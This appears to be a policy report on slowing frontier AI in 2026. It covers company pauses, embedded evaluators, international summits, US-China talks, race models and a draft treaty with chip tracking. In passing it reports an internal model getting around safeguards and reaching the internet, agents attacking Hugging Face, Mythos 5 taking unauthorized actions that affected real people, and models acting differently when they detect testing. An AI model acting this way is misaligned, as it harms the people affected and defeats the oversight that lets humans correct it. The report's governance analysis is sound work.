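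| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | Announced November 30, 2026 | Poorly so far, for the same reason |

The pledge that Anthropic dropped, from its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause if its models' abilities grew faster than its safety measures. TIME reported that under the new policy of February 2026, the company would delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. His promise is weaker than the old pledge because it depends on what the company's leaders believe about AI in general, rather than on whether the safeguards for a particular model are ready.

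OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. Other reports describe a two-week pause in August, and Lotz dates a delay to September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Some of these accounts may describe the same pause.

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It says that no incident prompted the delay. Separately, it has paused model releases, with no fixed end date, until it improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Some coverage wrongly described the pretraining delay as a six-week delay in releasing a model. Anthropic has also limited how its employees use one new model while it strengthens its monitoring.

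Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much. Nolan reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. These transfers may slow the company more than the delay does.

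The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. In the example above, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations from about four a year to 3.5. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but it calls its measures experiments and could also drop them. It also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and can use a new model for safety and security work from the first day.

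### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see this information and share their conclusions with the public. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

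In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But it can remove confidential information, as it did with most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Money could also affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Yet it has chosen Accenture, which was already its business partner in helping large companies use Claude. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture may do careful work, but it has a reason to avoid upsetting a valuable partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled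 how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be able to see, or how they should report their findings. An independent fund that AI companies must pay into could reduce the conflict of interest, because no company would choose or pay its own evaluator.

### Lost benefits and protected leaders

Slowing AI could also delay its benefits, an objection Amodei takes seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many preventable deaths.

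Companies could keep using existing models for medical research during a slowdown. In his June essay, Amodei noted that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through testing and approval, and he proposed ways to shorten this. Faster approval could make up for a few months' delay in frontier models. The loss of medical benefits is a much stronger objection to an indefinite halt. Amodei opposes such a halt partly for that reason and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

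Karpf thinks competition between AI companies is dangerous, but he objects to the industry policing itself. He points out that Amodei's company was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing AI development. A leading company could use rules that slow development to protect its position.

The risk varies among the five principles. A waiting period mainly holds back the leader, because a competitor still catching up does not advance the frontier and might not have to wait. Capability thresholds are more likely to protect the leader. If Anthropic had already released a model above a new threshold, a competitor might have to meet stricter conditions to build an equally good one. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same conditions to models already in use. They could also give the decisions to a public agency, which would answer much of Karpf's criticism.

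### Critics who want more

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability but calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small. If nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses people, a company could follow every procedure and still fail. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such systems, which strengthens this objection.

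Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI. In November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke at the protest.

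A ban would do more than a waiting period to prevent a runaway cycle, but officials would have to decide what it covers. AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so a ban on all AI assistance would disrupt ordinary work, while a ban on full automation could leave companies free to automate almost everything. Officials would also have to define a waiting period, but a mistake in that definition would do less damage, and lawmakers could lengthen the wait if the evidence became more worrying.

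## What international cooperation on AI risk exists?

Governments discuss AI risk at summits and the United Nations, sponsor joint scientific reports and compare their methods for testing models. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Almost none of this cooperation creates legal duties. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The EU's AI Act is much stricter and applies in 27 countries, but it is the EU's own legislation, not an agreement with outside powers such as the United States and China.

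| Channel | Members | Powers | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 countries in 2026 | None. Declarations are voluntary | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | None. It makes no policy recommendations | Second edition, February 2026 |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | None over companies. Members share methods and run joint tests | New name and British coordinator, December 2025 |
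| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly report on the evidence | Appointment of members, February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion only | First meeting planned for July 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to countries worldwide | **Legal duties** for countries that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| G7 code of conduct | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None. Companies choose whether to follow it | First company reports, April 2025 |
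| US–China dialogue | Two governments | None made public | Agreement on an incident channel, September 2026 |

### The summits turn to investment

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Leading developers also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

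At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks within limits they had set themselves. Some had not published a framework by the next summit, but California later made such documents compulsory for large developers.

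France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and made safety one topic alongside jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity to deal with AI's risks.

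About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against tightening their rules for American companies. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

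India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It dealt mainly with using AI in the economy and giving poorer countries access to it, and the Indian government announced more than $250 billion in investment pledges for infrastructure. This time the United States and Britain both signed the declaration, but it contained only voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

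The summits' change of subject partly reflects who attends. A country without a frontier developer may gain more from cheap access to AI than from rules for a few American and Chinese companies, and every host would like to announce investments. These are reasonable goals, but they left less time for frontier risks just as models were becoming more dangerous. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

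### Shared science and testing

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, leads the experts who write it. The report summarizes research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The second edition warned that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

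The network of AI institutes started in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes test the same models together to find out why their results differ, since a small change in method can make a model look safer or more dangerous. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

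Apart from the EU's AI Office, most of the institutes depend on companies' consent for access to unreleased models.

Staff at the American testing center, formerly CAISI, have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Other countries may trust its findings less if they think the White House could influence them.

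### Britain loses access to Mythos 5.1

A dispute in September 2026 showed how fragile voluntary testing is. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to it. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before its release, and that similar American organizations did get access.

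A month earlier, the institute had reported that the previous model, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions during testing. These actions affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Testing the public version of the new model would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable's filters block many requests about hacking and biology, so testing it reveals less about what the model could do if someone got around the filters. Before release, METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, but METR does not advise the British government on how to protect its hospitals or power grid.

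Anthropic did not make the decision alone. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had this policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it had said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones.

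Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22.

There is a case for patching American systems before sharing a model that finds software flaws. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its institute wanted the model only for testing. A delay also leaves British officials less time to prepare before criminals have similar tools.

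The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report citing the Telegraph, says that the White House had dropped its request by October 11, so American developers could again share models with the institute before release. It is unclear whether the institute then tested Mythos 5.1.

Voluntary testing therefore depends on the US government as well as the developer, and either could withdraw its consent again. A British law requiring developers to provide access would help only partly, because a company could avoid it by keeping a model out of Britain, and would face conflicting demands if the US government ordered it not to comply.

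### The UN, the Council of Europe and the G7

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Panel members serve as individuals for three years, and their yearly report cannot prescribe policy or cover military AI. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. The dialogue is open to every country, including many that had no part in writing the Bletchley declaration. Its organizers planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

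The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it that September. Signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it was still not in force a year after the first signatures.

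Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with these values. But the duties apply fully only to public authorities and companies working for them, and each country can decide how to address the risks from other companies. The convention also exempts national security and has no body that can fine a country for breaking it. It could help people who are treated unfairly by a government algorithm, but it does little to control how private companies train frontier models.

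The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 points include testing models, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on how they follow the code through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 20 organizations did so in the first round. The reports use the same questions, which makes companies easier to compare, but nobody audits the answers. At their summit in June 2025, the G7 leaders focused on helping governments and small firms use AI, much as the AI summits had.

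### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By September 24, US and Chinese officials had held a dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) calls it the countries' first in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, but it was only the first of a new series.

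Xi was in Washington that week for a three-day summit. He told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*. The governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on communication between their militaries in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

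An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning could calm the situation and help the hospitals stop the agents. But the sender would have to understand what was happening, and OpenAI needed days to understand its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

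Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Without an agreed threshold, each side could decide that an embarrassing incident was too minor to report.

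Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Two days earlier, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials had said the members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). But Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

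The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement.

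Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small battle. Either version would go beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but until both governments publish the same text, the agreement is only one official's account of a conversation.

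The governments had promised another session of the dialogue in November. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

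### China's reply and its own plans

China's government publicly rejected a slowdown in September, after Amodei called for one. White reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused American organizations of "fearmongering" and warned that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's support for chip controls and his plan for democracies to agree first gave Beijing reasons to be suspicious.

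Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, sounded more worried. He warned that AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information, and called for stronger protections. Chen and the American insiders both fear cyberattacks, but Chen was defending the Party's rule, while Amodei considers a dictatorship with powerful AI one of the main dangers. The two governments may therefore find it easier to cooperate against hackers and rogue agents than to agree on what AI should be allowed to say.

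China also wants to shape international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The Chinese government presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

In September 2026 Xi proposed a digital cloud platform for BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. White reports that the platform would support professional AI development and model training. China is also offering other countries open models that they can run themselves. These offers may appeal to governments that cannot afford to build frontier models and do not want to depend on American companies. They would spread the technology but would not by themselves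 limit what anyone builds.

### King Charles's meetings and the G20

Britain has tried to bring AI companies together through its monarch. On September 17, 2026, King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He also asked the guests to consider how to build the international cooperation on safety that more than a thousand AI company employees had requested in their July letter.

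The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the resulting ten principles at a second meeting on December 4. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, and they acknowledge "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The king can attract executives whom a minister might not, but he cannot make them follow the principles, which are also too general to audit.

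The British government has a more ambitious plan. In October it was already preparing to call for international AI regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would approve in Manchester in November 2027.

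The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would cover the governments that matter most for frontier models. But the group works by consensus, so Burnham would have to persuade Trump, who had rejected global AI regulation less than two weeks before. Even if Trump agreed, binding rules would require a separate treaty, because G20 declarations have no legal force.

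## Do lighter national rules hinder international agreement?

Andy Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement would ask governments to commit to measures that several of them have declined to require at home. Light national rules probably make such an agreement harder to reach and much harder to keep. Private companies build frontier models, so a government can only enforce a limit if it has legal power over those companies. An agreement is still possible, since bitter rivals have limited dangerous weapons before.

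### How light rules could get in the way

When one country drops a safety rule, its rivals may fear that their own companies will fall behind, and relax their rules too. Europe postponed part of the AI Act as one step in a program to become more competitive. But governments do not always give in to this pressure. South Korea's AI law took effect while Europe was preparing that delay, and China added labeling requirements in 2025.

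A government may also lack the power to do what it has promised. American officials can use the new incident channel with China only if they know about an incident, and no federal AI law requires developers to report one. California's law does require reports, but mostly after someone has been hurt, and they go to a state office.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had the same problem because it also covers private industry. The United States ratified it in April 1997. Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that let officials demand information from chemical companies, and international inspectors did not start visiting American chemical plants until 2000.

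A president could restore the reporting duty that Biden created under the Defense Production Act. But the next president could cancel it as easily as Trump did, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt a promise that depended on an executive order.

Light rules also leave officials with less experience in checking AI developers. Officials who test models and read incident reports learn which records a company keeps and how it might hide something, which they would also need to know to check a foreign developer. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together.

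Finally, a government that rejects rules at home has little standing to ask for them abroad. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said AI must develop under human control. China could reasonably ask why its companies should accept inspectors if American companies don't have to. Still, this is probably the least serious obstacle, because governments often accept unequal terms that benefit them. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five countries keep theirs.

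### A game with two states

A simple game shows why each of two states may prefer light rules even if both would be better off with strict ones. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B is strict | State B is light |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A is light** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

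If B is strict, A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from light ones. If B is light, A gets 1 from strict rules and 2 from light ones. Either way, A gets one point more from light rules, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose light rules and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Axios saw among AI companies.

Now suppose both states come to believe that a careless developer anywhere could cause a disaster everywhere. Being the only light state is then less attractive, so its value falls from 4 to 2.5. A's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability that B will be strict:

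- Strict rules give A 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Light rules give A 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Strict rules are better for A when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which means that *p*, A's estimate of the probability that B will be strict, must be more than two-thirds. If A thinks B is 80% likely to be strict, A can expect 2.6 from strict rules and 2.4 from light ones. At 50%, A can expect 2 from strict rules and 2.25 from light ones.

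In this version, national rules affect the outcome by changing what other states expect. A law in force, with inspectors and fines, gives a rival some reason to raise its estimate of *p*, and repealing the law gives it reason to lower that estimate. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could manage without trust if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. In the game, a state can dislike its rival and still think it more than two-thirds likely to comply.

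The game leaves out a lot. A shared danger should also lower the value of both states having light rules, which the example keeps at 2. If that value fell to 1.5, strict rules would be the better choice once *p* passed one-half, and if it fell below 1, they would be better at any *p*. Real governments also make this choice repeatedly, so they can punish a rival they catch cheating. But there are more than two governments, and they may disagree about the danger. A government that saw no danger would still value being the only state with light rules at 4 and would choose light rules whatever its rival did.

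Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument using the risk of extinction. He supposes that this risk is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither hurries. You have good reason to hurry if the rival will hurry anyway, but otherwise hurrying adds 40 percentage points of risk.

Whether restraint is worthwhile then depends on how much a government values winning. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at 0. Hurrying alone gives it 50 on average, while restraint gives it 90% of the value of a world it shares with its rival. Restraint is better only if it values the shared world at more than about 56, so a government that cared about little except dominance would still hurry.

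Carlsmith compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which each hunter does best by joining the hunt if the others do, and by hunting alone if they don't. He warns that in such a game, a government that assumes its rivals will cheat can bring about the race it fears. But he admits that a country that did not believe in the danger could make matters worse than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it might not want a slowdown even if everyone else joined.

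### What race models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

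The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can only win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The second team does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't be safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

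Better relations between rivals can reduce the risk of disaster even if nobody's technology changes. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

A national safety rule sets a minimum for *s*, the level of safety. If every team has to meet it, the rule makes the race safer without changing who is ahead. If only one country adopts it, a team elsewhere may win by being less careful, which is the standard argument for light rules. For the same reason, an international minimum is more valuable than a national one.

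The risk usually rises with the number of teams and with the amount of information about how capable they are. The finding about information complicates the case for inspections, because two countries that discovered they were nearly level might both race harder. Inspectors could reduce this problem by confirming that each side had stayed within agreed limits without revealing how good its models were.

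Later research gives more reason for hope. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, share the gains and the harm, and have little to lose if another company cheats. Governments can change several of these conditions, for example by punishing companies that cheat or making companies pay for harm.

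*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that regulation could help in a short race for a dominant position in AI, because developers who ignored safety tended to win at society's expense. In a longer race, strict rules sometimes did harm by discouraging risks that would have benefited society. Amodei's forecasts imply a short race, which strengthens the case for regulation.

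All these models simplify heavily. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything. If several countries reach similar capabilities within months of each other and none becomes dominant, a country gains less from being first and therefore loses less by being cautious.

### Agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons while preparing for a possible war with each other. The table compares four agreements.

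| Agreement | How members check on each other | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No routine inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program |
| SALT I (1972) | Satellites and other monitoring from outside | Both sides largely kept to its limits on missile launchers |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Inspectors on site | Destruction of 2,692 missiles. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
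| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declarations and inspections, including at private plants | Destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

These agreements show that rivals can cooperate without trust, and that inspections help. They are weaker evidence that domestic rules don't matter. Governments owned the missiles, so they could destroy them without regulating an industry. AI is more like chemicals, which private companies make for useful purposes but which someone could turn into weapons.

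Domestic restraint has sometimes preceded international agreement. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The Soviet Union signed the convention but violated it, so setting an example at home is a poor substitute for inspections.

Strict domestic rules can lead companies to support a treaty. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. By 1986 American CFC producers supported international limits, partly because they feared that stricter American rules would hurt only them. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol the next year. If the state laws on frontier AI became more demanding, American developers might similarly want their Chinese competitors to face the same duties.

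### When flexibility helps

Light national rules could plausibly make international agreement easier. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other but also need approval at home. The more deals each country could approve, the more likely one is to suit both. A country with a detailed law may have trouble accepting a treaty with different definitions. The EU took eight months to amend its AI Act even though its institutions broadly agreed on a delay.

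Climate agreements show the advantages and drawbacks of flexibility. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Nearly every country joined, but many promised too little. Under a similar agreement on AI, each government might publish its own safety plan. Such an agreement would be easy to sign but might not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

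The argument for flexibility applies to detailed requirements and does not justify leaving governments without any powers. A short law could let officials inspect developers and order them to stop training a model, while leaving most technical details to regulations that negotiators could later adjust. This would let a government bargain over those details and still carry out what it agreed to. Without such powers, it could sign almost any agreement but might be unable to comply.

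The coming change in Congress could help if it produces a law of this kind. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) suggests that the midterms could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. Leicht describes a similar sequence for slowing AI development, in which the industry agrees on a standard and a way to check compliance, then the government makes it law and eventually extends it abroad. But a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, which is as hard to get as a veto override.

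### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposals would restrict far more than any national law does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains how it would work.

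Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models. The ban could last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

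The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold above which the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply, so the treaty would ban every new model that those laws regulate. It would even ban retraining DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make future models stronger with the same computation.

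The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. But they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks, and that narrower deals would not last. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

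Another objection, from Carlsmith, is that an international body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could become dangerous, because it would concentrate power over the technology. This is a better argument for limiting the body's powers than for having no treaty, but MIRI's draft treaty would be hard to enforce without broad powers.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten review earlier drafts and recommend a milder treaty. It would require strict oversight of development above a computing threshold, including audits of models, security and company management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most of today's institutes have no such power, so member countries would first have to give it to them.

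### Counting chips

Inspectors could check compliance with limits on training by tracking AI chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. Large data centers also use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites.

Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls inside the chips.

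The limit of 16 chips leaves room for some secret training. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week and the 10²⁴ at which training is banned in about two years. A developer could go faster by linking many small sites, though this would make training less efficient and harder to hide.

Besides finding the chips, inspectors need to know whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested having chips occasionally save a record of the model's weights. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to see whether the log matched the records. This could reveal a false account of a training run without making the developer publish its model.

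Better training methods would gradually weaken any computing limit. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, close to the MIRI limit. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI methods. This ban is probably its least enforceable part, since a few people can do such research on small computers that satellites would not detect.

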